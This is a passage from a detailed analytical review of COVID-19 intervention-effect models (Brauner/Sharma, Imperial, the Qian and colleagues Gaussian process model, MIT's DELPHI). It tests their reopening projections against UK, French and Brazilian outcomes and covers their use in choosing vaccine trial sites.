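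They also tried a third model, which combined mobility with the measures, but cautioned against using it for inference. With data to 5 May, the 95% range for the lockdown coefficient was −0.23 to 4.25. For a country still at its starting R, the top of that range means a 97% cut in R, so the result was compatible with either no effect or a very large one. With data to July, the range narrowed to 0.23 to 1.43, a cut of roughly 11% to 61%, on top of any effect lockdown had by reducing movement.

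### More countries and narrower measures

Adding countries that combined or timed the measures differently can make their effects easier to separate. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, collected the dates of measures in 41 countries, 34 of them European, from January to the end of May 2020, and fitted a model to both cases and deaths. For any two measures, their data contained on average 504 days, added up across countries, on which one was in force without the other, and the lowest total for any pair was 148.

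They also replaced the broad category of lockdown with narrower measures. The ranges below are wide partly because they allow for differences between countries.

| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
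| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

(The figures for stricter limits on gatherings and for wider business closures include the effect of the milder versions.)

A modeller can use these estimates to simulate lifting one measure at a time. R0 averaged 3.3, and the full set of measures lowers R to about 0.75. Lifting the stay-at-home order raises R to 0.87, and reopening lower-risk businesses as well raises it to 0.97, just below 1. Reopening schools and universities while keeping everything else raises R from 0.75 to 1.2, but the prediction interval for the effect of closing them gives a range of 0.90 to 1.64. The epidemic would grow at the central estimate, but the range also includes values below 1, at which it would continue to shrink.

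The 38% estimate for education covers schools and universities together, because most countries closed both within a few days of each other and their effects can't be separated. It may also include the effect of people becoming more careful because the closures alarmed them. The estimate is therefore hard to compare with the small effect of schools in the Victorian model, which came largely from assumptions about contacts between pupils.

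Brauner and colleagues reran their analysis under 206 alternative conditions. The median effect of stay-at-home orders was below 17.5% in 96% of them, and the median effect of closing schools and universities was above 35% in 96%. Sharma and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, put an earlier version of the analysis through harder tests. They built eight models with different structures, including Imperial's, and checked how well each predicted six regions left out of the data used to fit it. They also left one measure at a time out of each model's data to check whether the estimates for the others changed.

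The models that performed better on both tests included random variation in transmission from day to day. Imperial's model lacked this, so every lasting change in R had to be attributed to one of the measures. Sharma and colleagues dropped the models without random variation and found that the remaining six ranked the measures in broadly the same order. This is slightly circular, because they rejected some models partly for giving unstable estimates and then reported that the estimates from the rest were stable. However, the remaining models also gave better predictions for unseen regions, which is an independent reason to prefer them. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* is a useful outside check because it applies another team's model to Brauner and colleagues' data and finds smaller effects but a very similar ranking.

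Sharma and colleagues also worked out what such an estimate means when a measure's true effect varies with circumstances. In one simplified version of their model, the factor for a measure is:

exp(−αᵢ) = (geometric mean of R) / (geometric mean of the R predicted without measure i)

Both means cover only the days and countries in which the measure was in force, so the estimate is an average over the situations in which governments used it. Governments nearly always added stay-at-home orders after all the other measures, so the 13% describes the effect of adding one to an otherwise complete set of restrictions. An official who wants to lift the stay-at-home order first can use this estimate if lifting a measure reverses the effect of imposing it. The estimate does not apply to a country where schools, bars and offices are open. The estimate for mask rules has the same limitation, because countries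 in these data introduced them only when several other measures were already in force.

### Why Imperial and Brauner disagree about lockdown

The 81% effect for lockdown and the 13% effect for a stay-at-home order are not directly comparable because they refer to different things. Brauner and colleagues point out that Imperial's "lockdown" included the effects of several measures that their own study counted separately. Neil Ferguson, one of the Imperial authors, later told the Science Media Centre that the policies described as lockdown "varied dramatically between countries", which made the term hard to define.

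Definitions account for only part of the gap, though. Suppose a government lifts an Imperial-style lockdown by ending the stay-at-home order, reopening all businesses and raising the limit on gatherings from 10 people to 1,000, while keeping schools and universities closed. R would then rise to about 1.6 by Brauner and colleagues' central estimates and about 3.5 by Imperial's. At 1.6, the government would have some weeks to reverse the decision, whereas at 3.5 infections would more than triple every generation. Brauner and colleagues' figure is more credible because they used data from more countries and their model did not have to attribute every change in R to a measure. It still depends on observational data, and they did not include any period in which a country had lifted a measure.

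### Smaller effects in the second wave

The effects also changed over time. In the autumn of 2020, many European governments imposed restrictions region by region, which gave modellers more variation to compare. *A dataset of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 in Europe* covers 114 regions in seven countries from August 2020 to early January 2021. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), by a team that now included Flaxman and others from the Imperial study, estimated the effects of second-wave measures. Closing businesses, closing schools and banning gatherings still reduced transmission, but by less than in the spring.

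The team attributes this mainly to the precautions that people and organisations had since adopted. A shop that limits customer numbers and enforces distancing causes fewer infections, so closing it prevents fewer. This can make a large difference to a simulated reopening. If R is 0.9 and closing businesses blocks 27% of transmission, as in the spring, reopening them raises R to 1.23. If the effect has halved, R rises only to 1.04. The halved effect applies only while the precautions last, so a simulation in which a government drops them along with the closures would need a larger estimate.

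### Lifting everything and lifting one thing

The studies agree much more about the combined effect of the measures than about the effect of each one. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R fell by 82% in all, while Brauner and colleagues put the combined effect of the measures they studied at 77%, with a range of 67% to 85%. Soltesz and colleagues, despite their criticism, wrote that the measures had "indisputably contributed" to slowing the virus. Flaxman argued in January 2021 that so many second and third lockdowns had taken place that anyone could see their effects in the curves without a model. He gave Ireland as an example in a reply printed in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021). If he is right, this is also evidence about combined effects, since a lockdown usually consists of many rules that begin together.

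As in Illinois, however, lifting every rule would not end voluntary caution. Flaxman and colleagues called their scenario without measures "illustrative only", since people would have become more careful anyway. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applies three methods to American data and finds that methods without an explicit control group tend to overestimate the effects of government measures because people also change their behaviour voluntarily.

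Sweden, which did not lock down, gives some idea of how much a mandatory lockdown would have added to voluntary caution. According to *The unseen toll*, earlier studies estimated that a lockdown there would have reduced COVID-19 deaths by 34% up to mid-May 2020, or by as much as 47% up to the end of June. These estimates are for a package of rules in a country where people were already careful, so they are more relevant to a reopening than a comparison with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour. They depend on how well data from other countries can show what would have happened in Sweden under a lockdown.

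Recent work has not made the effects of single measures much clearer. *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Germany's official evaluation of its restrictions with nine statistical methods and found the effects uncertain and inconsistent. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review from 2025, could record only the direction of the effect for many of the modelling studies it covered, because they did not report a numerical effect with a confidence interval.

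## Borrowing evidence from similar countries: a forecast of Britain's reopening in 2020

*When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) models a policy's effect as depending on the country, and estimates it largely from other countries with similar characteristics. In Imperial's eleven-country model, by contrast, every measure except the last had the same effect in each country. Qian and colleagues trained their model on data from 170 countries up to 8 May 2020, and projected British deaths under the reopening plan that the government published three days later. The government followed that plan fairly closely, so the projection is unusually easy to compare with what happened.

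### How the model works

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a limited number of observations. It starts from a mean function, which is the best guess before seeing any data, and a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two points are. Each observation shifts the estimate away from the initial guess, and the shift is larger at points more similar to the observed one. The estimate at each point is a normal distribution, which gives a range of likely values.

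Qian and colleagues call their model a compartmental Gaussian process. It has two layers, each with its own Gaussian process. The upper layer estimates how fast the virus spreads in a given country under given policies. Its inputs are 35 features of the country, such as GDP per capita, population density and the share of people over 65, and nine yes-or-no policy indicators. Qian and colleagues list the nine in their appendix:

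- school closure
- workplace closure
- stay-at-home requirements
- limits on gatherings
- cancelled public events
- closed public transport
- limits on movement within the country
- limits on international travel
- a public information campaign

The upper layer turns these inputs into a number, f, and a formula converts f into the transmission rate:

β = 2β̄ × sigmoid(f), where sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ)

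The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so β lies between 0 and 2β̄. The reference value β̄ comes from early data from Wuhan, and a country with f = 0 has this rate. If β̄ corresponds to an R of 2.5, a country with f = −1.4 has an R of 0.99. If reopening workplaces then raises f to −0.9, R rises to 1.45.

The lower layer models each country's deaths over time with a separate Gaussian process. Each process's mean function is the death curve from an SEIR model that uses the upper layer's β and has an extra compartment for deaths. The Gaussian process then adjusts this curve towards the recorded deaths. This correction weakens further into the forecast, so the projection gradually returns to the SEIR curve.

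To simulate a counterfactual, the modeller changes one indicator from a chosen date, for example switching school closure from 1 to 0, and leaves the other eight indicators and all the country's features unchanged. The upper layer produces a new β, which the SEIR model uses to produce a new death curve. Unlike a fixed multiplier, this method allows the effect of the change to vary by country and with the other measures in force.

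But β depends only on the measures in force at the time, so lifting a measure exactly reverses the effect of imposing it. The British data ended before the government had lifted any measures, so they contained no evidence on whether this was true in Britain.

### When Sweden can stand in for Norway

Qian and colleagues give the example of simulating Norway, which locked down, under Sweden's looser policy. The modeller combines Norway's 35 features with Sweden's policy indicators. No country has this exact combination, so the model relies on the countries closest to it, including Sweden.

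How far it relies on Sweden depends on the kernel. In the simplest case, with Sweden as the only observation and no noise, the estimate for Norway is:

average + k × (Sweden's value − average)

Here k is the similarity between the two countries, from 0 to 1. If k is 0.8, the estimate moves 80% of the way from the average to Sweden's value, and its standard deviation shrinks to 60% of what it was. If k is 0.2, the estimate moves only 20% of the way and the standard deviation hardly shrinks. The model is therefore less certain about a policy that no similar country has tried, but it only accounts for differences between countries that its inputs record.

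The estimate is right only if countries with the same features and indicators do not differ in other ways that affect both their policies and their deaths. *A nationally-implemented AI solution for Covid-19*, a 2020 talk by van der Schaar, lists this assumption as "No unobserved confounders". The assumption is hard to meet. If Norway locked down partly because its people were more worried about the virus than Swedes were, they would have been more careful even without a lockdown, and Sweden's deaths would overstate the deaths Norway would have had. None of the 35 features measures public worry, trust in government or the number of infected travellers who arrived in February.

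The features can also be correlated with transmission without affecting it. In the fitted model, countries with more doctors, more overweight adults and higher measles vaccination tended to have a higher R0 before lockdown. Doctors and measles vaccination presumably don't increase transmission themselves, but they are more common in rich countries, which also had more air travel and recorded deaths more completely. Such features can improve a forecast, but two countries with similar features may still respond differently to a lockdown.

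The indicators must also mean the same thing in both countries. A yes-or-no indicator can't represent Sweden's partial school closure. Even similar rules can affect behaviour differently in neighbouring countries. *Assessment of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown* finds that England's lockdown in the autumn of 2020 changed behaviour less than Wales's, although the policies were similar. England and Wales are closer to each other on most of the 35 features than Sweden and Norway are to many of the countries in the data.

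### The accuracy tests

Qian and colleagues tested the model mainly by forecasting deaths one and two weeks ahead. For the United States they made forecasts before, during and after the spring peak, and compared them with those of the models listed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These are the errors in total deaths over 14 days:

| Forecast date | Full model | Trained on US data only | IHME | CDC ensemble |
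|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 1,396 | 4,380 | 2,289 | – |
| 11 April | 4,518 | 8,260 | 10,129 | 8,188 |
| 25 April | 611 | 881 | 9,999 | 5,091 |

(IHME is the University of Washington model that the White House often cited. The ensemble combines 16 models.)

At seven days, the full model's errors were 867, 1,906 and 439. These were good results for the time, although Los Alamos National Laboratory did better over the two weeks from 11 April, with an error of 3,161. Data from other countries helped in five of the six American tests. The exception was the seven-day forecast from 28 March, where the version with only American data had a lower error of 642.

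The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (2020) and published its reviews. One reviewer called the use of cumulative deaths flawed and asked for the forecast errors in daily deaths. In the UK, for example, cumulative deaths hid large daily errors. Over about two weeks from 25 April, Imperial's forecast missed the total by only 29 deaths, while the new model missed it by 761. But Imperial's average error on a single day was 164 deaths, against 58 for the new model. Its error in the total was small because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

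Another reviewer asked why the tests stopped at two weeks when the paper also made projections for several months, and pointed out that the team had not tried to validate these. In response, the team added a 30-day test and a score for the whole predicted range. The results for the UK, again from 25 April, were much worse at the longer horizon:

| Model | Average error in daily UK deaths, 14 days | 30 days |
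|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 58 | 231 |
| IHME | 288 | 259 |
| YYG, by an independent forecaster | 178 | 140 |

The UK was recording about 540 deaths a day over the 14 days and 410 over the 30, so the error grew from roughly a tenth of daily deaths to more than half. At 30 days the model also had the worst score of the three for its predicted range. It did better elsewhere, with the smallest daily error in six of the nine countries tested at each horizon. But these tests had already suggested that the model might forecast Britain poorly before anyone used it to project the summer.

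The same reviewer wanted the team to use only the figures available on each forecast date, because the other models had forecast in real time. Qian and colleagues had used data downloaded on 8 May. They replied that later revisions were negligible, since the American total up to 25 April had changed by 456 deaths, or 0.88%, and the British total had not changed. The American revision, though small compared with all deaths, is about as large as the model's seven-day error from that date. The first reviewer also noted that the competing models lacked the 35 country features, which might explain some of the improvement. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the additional tests convinced the reviewers, who raised their scores.

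### The projections for Britain

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard set out the plan's three steps in *Government's recovery strategy paper*. From 13 May, people could exercise outdoors more than once a day. From 1 June at the earliest, primary schools would begin a phased return and non-essential shops would open. From 4 July at the earliest, some of the remaining businesses, including hospitality, would open.

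Qian and colleagues projected three futures for the UK:

- Under the government's plan, deaths would level off at around 200 a day.
- If the lockdown stayed, they would fall below 100 a day in August, saving 6,215 lives compared with the plan.
- If everything reopened in June, a second peak would follow in August and September, though its size was very uncertain.

They also estimated that locking down a week earlier in March would have saved 13,827 lives and that locking down a week later would have led to 22,405 more deaths.

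The official count of deaths within 28 days of a positive test, by date of report, gives the following totals for the UK:

| Month in 2020 | Deaths | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| June | 2,951 | 98 |
| July | 796 | 26 |
| August | 312 | 10 |
| September | 642 | 21 |

Deaths passed through 200 a day at the end of May and kept falling. They did not return to that level until late October.

This comparison slightly overstates the model's error, because its training data used an older definition of a COVID-19 death. Until August, England counted anyone who died after ever testing positive. Switching to a 28-day limit removed 5,377 deaths from the total, according to UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020). The difference was largest in the summer. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) gives 2,086 deaths in England in July under the old definition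 and 574 under the new one. The old figure is still only 67 a day, a third of the projection. For June the old count would have been closer to 200, so the model's error that month was smaller than the table suggests.

Death certificates, which don't depend on a time limit after a test, show the same decline. The ONS, the British statistics office, reported that deaths involving COVID-19 in England and Wales had fallen for 20 weeks in a row by 4 September. They then began to rise, and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries reported 215 deaths for the last full week of September, or about 31 a day.

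### Why the projection missed

Britain's reopening differed too little from the plan for policy to be the main reason July's deaths were a third of the projection or less. In July the UK Government's *The next chapter in our plan to rebuild* (2020) stated, "We have followed our plan and the virus is in retreat". Shops in England opened on 15 June, two weeks after the plan's earliest date, and pubs on 4 July. Scotland and Wales reopened more slowly, but they account for a small share of British deaths.

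The model may have overestimated the effect of reopening, but this can't be the whole explanation either. Its lockdown projection had deaths staying above 100 a day until August. They actually fell below 100 in June by the 28-day count, and by July on the older count, with shops open. Reopening shops can hardly have reduced deaths, so the lockdown projection must also have been too high.

The decline was already visible when the team made its projections. By the 28-day count, deaths fell from about 840 a day in the week to 24 April to about 500 in the week to 8 May. If deaths had kept falling by the same percentage each week, they would have reached 35 a day in mid-July and 11 in mid-August, which is close to what happened and more accurate than the model's projections. The model may have done worse because its long projections return to the SEIR curve, whose transmission rate depends partly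 on data from other countries, and so lost the fast decline in the British data.

The projection for the plan overestimated R by a modest 15% to 22%, which was enough to turn a rapid decline into a plateau. Assuming five days per generation, the level deaths it projected imply an R of 1, while the actual decline from early May to mid-July implies about 0.82 by the 28-day count and 0.87 by the older one. The model's lockdown projection implies an R of about 0.92.

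It is harder to say how much of that error came from the policy effect. Deaths in June came mostly from infections in May and early June, when the government had lifted very little, so they are evidence about transmission under lockdown. Deaths in July and August are evidence about the reopening, but the weather was also warmer by then, people remained cautious, and testing and mask use increased. The model had no inputs for any of these factors. If reopening raised transmission and these factors lowered it, the model could have estimated the policy effect correctly and still forecast the wrong number of deaths. The team later added weather and mobility data when it turned the model into a tool for governments, the Policy Impact Predictor, according to the van der Schaar Lab's *COVID-19* page. Van der Schaar's slides also include masks, testing and contact tracing among the policies.

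The nine switches also could not fully represent the plan. Some primary-school pupils were to return in phases, so schools would be neither fully open nor fully closed, and Qian and colleagues do not explain how they coded this. The UK Government's *Our plan to rebuild* (2020) made each step conditional on controlling the virus. If deaths had stayed at 200 a day, the government might well have delayed the later steps, so the plateau projected under a fixed timetable may never have been a likely outcome of the plan.

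The estimate that keeping the lockdown would have saved 6,215 lives is probably far too high, although it can't be tested directly because Britain did not keep the lockdown. By the 28-day count, the UK recorded about 4,060 deaths in June, July and August. The older count would give a larger total, but for the estimate to be right, the lockdown would still have had to prevent most of those deaths. Even if the model had the right percentage effect on transmission, it applied that effect to an epidemic much larger than the real one.

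### Why accurate short forecasts were not enough

Deaths lag infections by about three weeks, so most people who died during a 14-day test period had caught the virus before it began. Doubling the effect of every policy from the forecast date onwards would therefore barely change the forecast of deaths over those 14 days.

Britain's lockdown also lasted throughout the two-week test, so that test included no change of policy. The 30-day test ended on 25 May, only twelve days after the first small easing. The model could pass both tests even if its estimate of the effect of reopening was badly wrong.

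Like the two models of an events ban and a lockdown in the European example, two versions of this model could give identical forecasts while workplaces stay closed but very different ones once workplaces reopen.

The structure of this model makes the problem worse. Over a week or two, the lower layer can keep the forecast close to the recent trend even if the upper layer has the wrong transmission rate. Over several months that correction fades, and the projection depends mainly on the upper layer, which also contains the policy effects. The short tests therefore mostly checked the lower layer, which matters least for projecting a reopening.

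Using other countries' data could have improved the forecasts even if policy effects don't transfer between countries. Italy's epidemic began earlier than Britain's or America's, so the model could have learned from Italian data how quickly deaths usually decline after a peak, without correctly estimating the effect of closing schools. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested that the full model may instead have overfitted when the team trained it on one country.

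A harder test would be to train the model on data up to the day before a country lifts a restriction, specify which restriction ends, and compare predicted deaths with actual deaths one to three months later. Repeating this for many countries would show whether the model predicts larger increases in deaths for the countries that go on to have them. The test still wouldn't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, but a model with the wrong policy effects would be much less likely to pass.

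## Reversing a fitted policy effect: the DELPHI reopening scenarios

Qian and colleagues gave their model a list of policies and let it learn how each one affected transmission. In *Forecasting COVID-19 and Analyzing the Effect of Government Interventions*, Li, Tazi Bouardi and colleagues (2020) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first fitted a transmission curve to each area's cases and deaths without using any policy data. They then compared the curves with the dates of government measures and used the result to simulate lifting those measures. Their model is called DELPHI, short for Differential Equations Lead to Predictions of Hospitalizations and Infections.

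### The response curve

DELPHI extends the SEIR model to 11 states, which separate infected people by whether a test detects them, whether they go to hospital and whether they die. New infections follow the usual equation, except that the transmission rate changes over time:

dS/dt = −αγ(t)SI

γ(t) = (2/π) × arctan(−(t − t₀)/k) + 1

Here α is the area's baseline infection rate and γ(t) is the response curve, which represents government measures and the accompanying changes in behaviour. The curve starts near 2, passes through 1 on day t₀ and then approaches 0. A smaller k makes the fall more sudden. With t₀ = 10 and k = 5, the values Li and colleagues use to illustrate the curve, γ is 1.70 on day 0, 1.50 on day 5, 0.50 on day 15 and 0.30 on day 20.

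The team fitted seven parameters for each area, including α, t₀ and k, and took the rest from medical studies. They assumed that tests detect 20% of infections everywhere. They also assumed that infectious people stop infecting others after a median of two days, because even those with undetected infections stay at home.

This curve can fall but never rise. That suited March and April 2020, when governments were adding restrictions, but the model could not fit an epidemic that had started growing again after a reopening. In late June the team added a term that allows a resurgence. The reopening scenarios below use the original curve.

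Using data up to 27 April, the model predicted total cases over the next 15 days with a median error of 5.8% across 167 areas, and total deaths with a median error of 10.6%. Like the short tests of Qian and colleagues' model, these tests are limited because most countries had not yet reopened and the errors are in cumulative totals.

### Reading policy effects off the curve

To estimate policy effects, the team sorted government measures from 1 January to 19 May into four groups: limits on travel and work, limits on gatherings, school closures and stay-at-home orders. They found only five combinations of these in the 167 areas. For each combination, they averaged γ(t) over all the days and areas in which it was in force, and divided by the average for days without measures:

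pᵢ = (average γ under combination i) / (average γ with no measures)

The result, pᵢ, is the share of the original infection rate that remains. The table below gives Li and colleagues' estimates, with one standard deviation, and the values of R they imply. An area-day is one area for one day.

| Measures in force | Area-days | Infection rate remaining | R if R0 is 2.5 | R if R0 is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
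| None | 2,142 | 100% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Travel and work | 2,049 | 88.9 ± 4.5% | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| Travel, work and gatherings | 340 | 59.0 ± 5.2% | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Travel, work, gatherings and schools | 1,460 | 41.7 ± 4.3% | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Stay-at-home order | 6,585 | 25.6 ± 3.7% | 0.64 | 0.77 |

To simulate reopening schools, the modeller moves up one row in the table, from 41.7% to 59.0%. If R0 is 2.5, this raises R from about 1.04 to 1.48, and an almost flat epidemic grows roughly tenfold in a month, assuming five days per generation. The team estimated the difference between the two rows at 17.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.7. One standard deviation either way gives an R of 1.31 to 1.64. The 59.0% figure is also based on the least data of any in the table, 340 area-days, which is under 3% of the total.

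The 17.3 points are a share of the original infection rate. As a share of the transmission that remained when schools closed, the reduction is 29%. Li and colleagues call gathering limits the most effective single policy because the limits removed 29.9 points, compared with about 16 for adding a stay-at-home order. But the order removed a larger share of the remaining transmission, 39% compared with 34% for gathering limits. This share is more useful to an official deciding what to lift next, because it gives the factor by which R will rise.

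### The missing combinations

Each of the five combinations after the first adds one group of measures to the previous combination, so the estimates cover lifting measures only in the reverse order. An official with the first three groups in force can look up the effect of reopening schools, but there is no figure for reopening offices or allowing large gatherings while schools stay closed, because no area in the data had either arrangement. Of the ten ways to remove one group from a combination, only four produce another of the five.

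A modeller can fill the gaps only by making an assumption. Limits on travel and work cut the infection rate by 11.1% when governments introduced them alone. Again with an R0 of 2.5, dropping these limits while schools stay closed and gatherings stay restricted raises R from 1.04 to 1.17 if the effects multiply, or to 1.32 if they add. Sharma and colleagues' example of schools and businesses had the same ambiguity, and the data cannot resolve it in either case.

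The four groups are also broad. Workplace closures and international travel controls both count as limits on travel and work, although ending a quarantine rule for tourists is a very different decision from reopening every office. Closing public transport counts as a limit on gatherings.

### What the averages can't separate

Even the four steps that did occur are doubtful, because γ(t) falls over time whatever the measures do. For example, a government might limit travel and work on day 0, ban gatherings on day 5, close schools on day 10 and order people to stay at home on day 15, while γ follows the illustrative curve above with t₀ = 10 and k = 5. Averaging γ over each five-day period and dividing by the average for the five days before day 0 would give remaining infection rates of 92%, 73%, 41% and 22%.

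This calculation contains no information about what any measure achieved, although its figures look much like the published ones. It would produce the same numbers if the gathering ban had caused the entire drop in transmission, or if people had become more careful as deaths rose. Measures that were usually introduced late get low values of pᵢ partly because of that timing.

The real estimates are better than this example, because 167 areas acted at different speeds and some had lower curves than others at the same stage. But DELPHI still has a severe form of the European studies' identifiability problem, which may explain why its estimated effect of stay-at-home orders is three times what Brauner and colleagues found (39% against 13%). With an R0 of 2.5, lifting only the stay-at-home order raises R from 0.64 to just above 1 in DELPHI, but R stays below 1 under Brauner and colleagues' central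 estimates.

### The easing formula

To simulate easing from combination i to combination j on day tc, Li and colleagues add a correction to the area's own fitted curve from that day on:

γ′(t) = γ(t) + (pⱼ − pᵢ) × min[(2 − γ(tc))/(1 − pᵢ), γ(tc)/pᵢ]

The difference pⱼ − pᵢ is the step between two rows of the table, and the minimum scales it to the area's curve. The smaller of the two terms is usually γ(tc)/pᵢ, an estimate of what γ would be in that area on that day without any measures. The other term is smaller when γ(tc) is more than twice pᵢ, and it keeps the corrected curve from starting above 2.

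Suppose γ has fallen to 0.30 in a country that has closed schools and limited gatherings, travel and work. Reopening the schools gives:

0.30/0.417 = 0.72

0.72 × (0.590 − 0.417) = 0.124

γ′ = 0.30 + 0.124 = 0.424

Transmission rises by 41% on the day of the change, the same factor as in the table. So the formula applies the world-average step to the country's own starting level, and the correction is small if the country's curve has already fallen very low.

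The correction then stays constant while the original curve keeps falling. If γ would have dropped to 0.20 some weeks later, γ′ is 0.324, which is 62% higher instead of 41%. The relative effect of opening schools therefore grows with time because the correction is added, whereas multiplying would have kept the ratio fixed. The team had no evidence that the effect grows. The baseline has a related flaw. Transmission under unchanged restrictions drifts towards zero in the model, but real restrictions don't keep getting stronger by themselves.

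### France and Brazil

The team ran the formula for several countries, with the policy changing on 16 June 2020. Their data ended on 19 May, so the model had to forecast the four weeks before the change as well as the four weeks after it.

They expected easing to have little effect on infections in France because the peak had long passed. France was already reopening, and it did not have a large new wave by mid-July. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) lists 162,390 confirmed cases there as of 15 July and classes the epidemic as clusters of cases, not community transmission. Immunity can't explain the absence of a large wave, even allowing for undetected infections. At the model's 20% detection rate, the confirmed total corresponds to about 812,000 infections, a little over 1% of the population. If France had detected only 5% of its infections, about 95% of the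 population would still have been susceptible.

The forecast was right, but it was easy to get right because Li and colleagues presented the scenario as cumulative cases, which can change little even when an epidemic is growing fast. If a country has had 160,000 cases and has 400 new ones a day, its total after a month will be about 172,000 if daily cases stay level and 182,000 if they triple over the month. On a cumulative chart, those two lines are close together. France's second wave came in the autumn, long after the scenario ended.

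For Brazil, the team projected up to 6.8 million additional cases by 15 July if the country loosened its measures, and almost 1.9 million even under a stay-at-home order. They described easing there as potentially catastrophic.

WHO had recorded 1,884,967 cases in Brazil by 15 July. The stay-at-home scenario projected nearly as many cases for one month as Brazil had recorded in the whole epidemic by then. Brazil reported 20,286 new cases on 15 July and 34,177 two days later, according to The Express Tribune's *Covid-19 outbreak reaches plateau in Brazil* (2020), so the month probably added no more than about a million. On that estimate, the stay-at-home projection was roughly double the actual increase, and the worst easing scenario was nearly seven times as high.

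Li and colleagues do not state when they started counting additional cases. If they started on 19 May, when their data ended, the stay-at-home projection was closer to the actual count but still too high, because some of Brazil's 1.88 million cases came before that date.

Under-detection matters more here because the verdict depends on whether the model's figures are detected cases or all infections. Its chart shows detected cases, which are comparable with WHO's figures. At 20% detection, 6.8 million detected cases would mean 34 million infections in a month, about 16% of all Brazilians. If the 6.8 million and 1.9 million were instead all infections, they would correspond to 1.36 million and 380,000 detected cases, and the actual count would fall between those two numbers.

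A constant detection rate, even a wrong one, has little effect on this comparison because the team fitted the model to detected cases. A falling rate could explain the twofold gap if Brazil detected half as large a share of its infections in July as in May, which could happen if testing failed to keep up with a growing epidemic. A simpler explanation is that the model was fitted only to the steep growth up to 19 May, and its curve for Brazil evidently did not flatten enough. On 17 July Michael Ryan, a WHO director, said that the rise in Brazil was "no longer exponential".

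The 6.8 million figure cannot be judged in the same way, because it assumed a sweeping change of policy on a particular day. The 1.9 million figure is more informative, because Li and colleagues treated Brazil as a country with a stay-at-home policy, which makes that scenario the unchanged baseline. It should have been the lowest of the set, but recorded cases were lower still. Whatever Brazil's governments did that month, the model had overestimated the epidemic before the easing formula was applied, as Qian and colleagues' model did with Britain's lockdown.

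### Why lifting may not undo imposing

Like Qian and colleagues' model, the formula assumes that lifting a measure exactly reverses the effect of imposing it. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that the resurgence could be smaller than the model predicts if many people keep their distance after the rules end.

Two problems make the simulated rebound too large. People who learned in March to work from home or avoid crowds may continue out of habit in June. The average effects attributed to the measures also include caution that was voluntary from the start, which repealing the measures can't reverse.

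A study of 131 countries, published in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* and summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), found that R responded one to three weeks after governments introduced or lifted measures, with a longer delay after lifting. The difference makes sense if people obey a closure at once but return to their old contacts gradually, as modellers of England's 2021 reopening later assumed. DELPHI, however, applies the whole correction on day tc.

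Either departure makes a large difference over a one-month scenario. The table shows the effect of reopening schools over six five-day generations, with an R0 of 2.5.

| Assumption | Daily infections after 30 days, compared with keeping schools closed |
|---|---|
| Full effect at once, as in DELPHI | 8.0 times |
| Full effect after 15 days | 2.8 times |
| Half the effect, at once | 3.1 times |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so a month of data after a reopening may not be enough to distinguish a delayed rebound from a permanently weaker one. In a delayed rebound, R eventually reaches 1.48, so an official who sees little growth in the first weeks would be wrong to conclude that the reopening was safe. If people's habits permanently halve the effect of reopening, R stays at 1.26.

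The rebound may also be larger than the original reduction. An announcement that schools are open again may persuade people that the danger has passed, and they may then drop precautions that no rule required. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which covers 170 countries, finds that introducing measures in Europe was broadly associated with a fall in R, while relaxing them had more varied effects around the world. Some of that variation probably arises because governments tend to lift measures when cases are low, and many did so at the start of summer. Still, the finding is poor support for a formula that always treats the effect of lifting a measure as the exact reverse of imposing it. To estimate how much of the reduction is lost, and how fast, modellers need data from places that have lifted measures, and few areas had done so by 19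 May.

### Choosing sites for a vaccine trial

These errors mattered much less for one use of the scenarios. In May 2020 Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson, began working with the MIT team to decide where to test its COVID-19 vaccine. The trial was due to start in September, so the forecasts had to reach about four months ahead.

*Behind Covid-19 vaccine development* (Park, 2021) explains that the trial was event-based, meaning it measured how well the vaccine worked from the number of participants who fell ill. In a place with little infection, researchers would wait a long time for enough cases. Janssen therefore wanted sites where the virus would be spreading widely in the autumn. Because nobody knew what governments would do by then, the team ran the model under a range of policies, from severe restrictions to none.

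For this purpose, the model needs to rank places correctly. If it predicts 400 weekly cases per 100,000 people in one region and 100 in another, and both figures are double the true values, Janssen still picks the right region. A region that ranks near the top under every policy is a good choice even if the modeller doesn't know which policy its government will follow. Errors that differ between places can change the ranking, but a twofold error rarely matters when one place has ten times as much infection as another.

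Li and colleagues simulated the whole world under one policy, with limits on gatherings, travel and work from 16 June, and identified the United States, India and Brazil as among the countries with large and worsening epidemics. On 15 July these three had the most new cases in WHO's table, with 58,720 in the United States, 29,429 in India and 20,286 in Brazil. Although the projected numbers for Brazil were far off, it was still a sensible place to look for trial sites.

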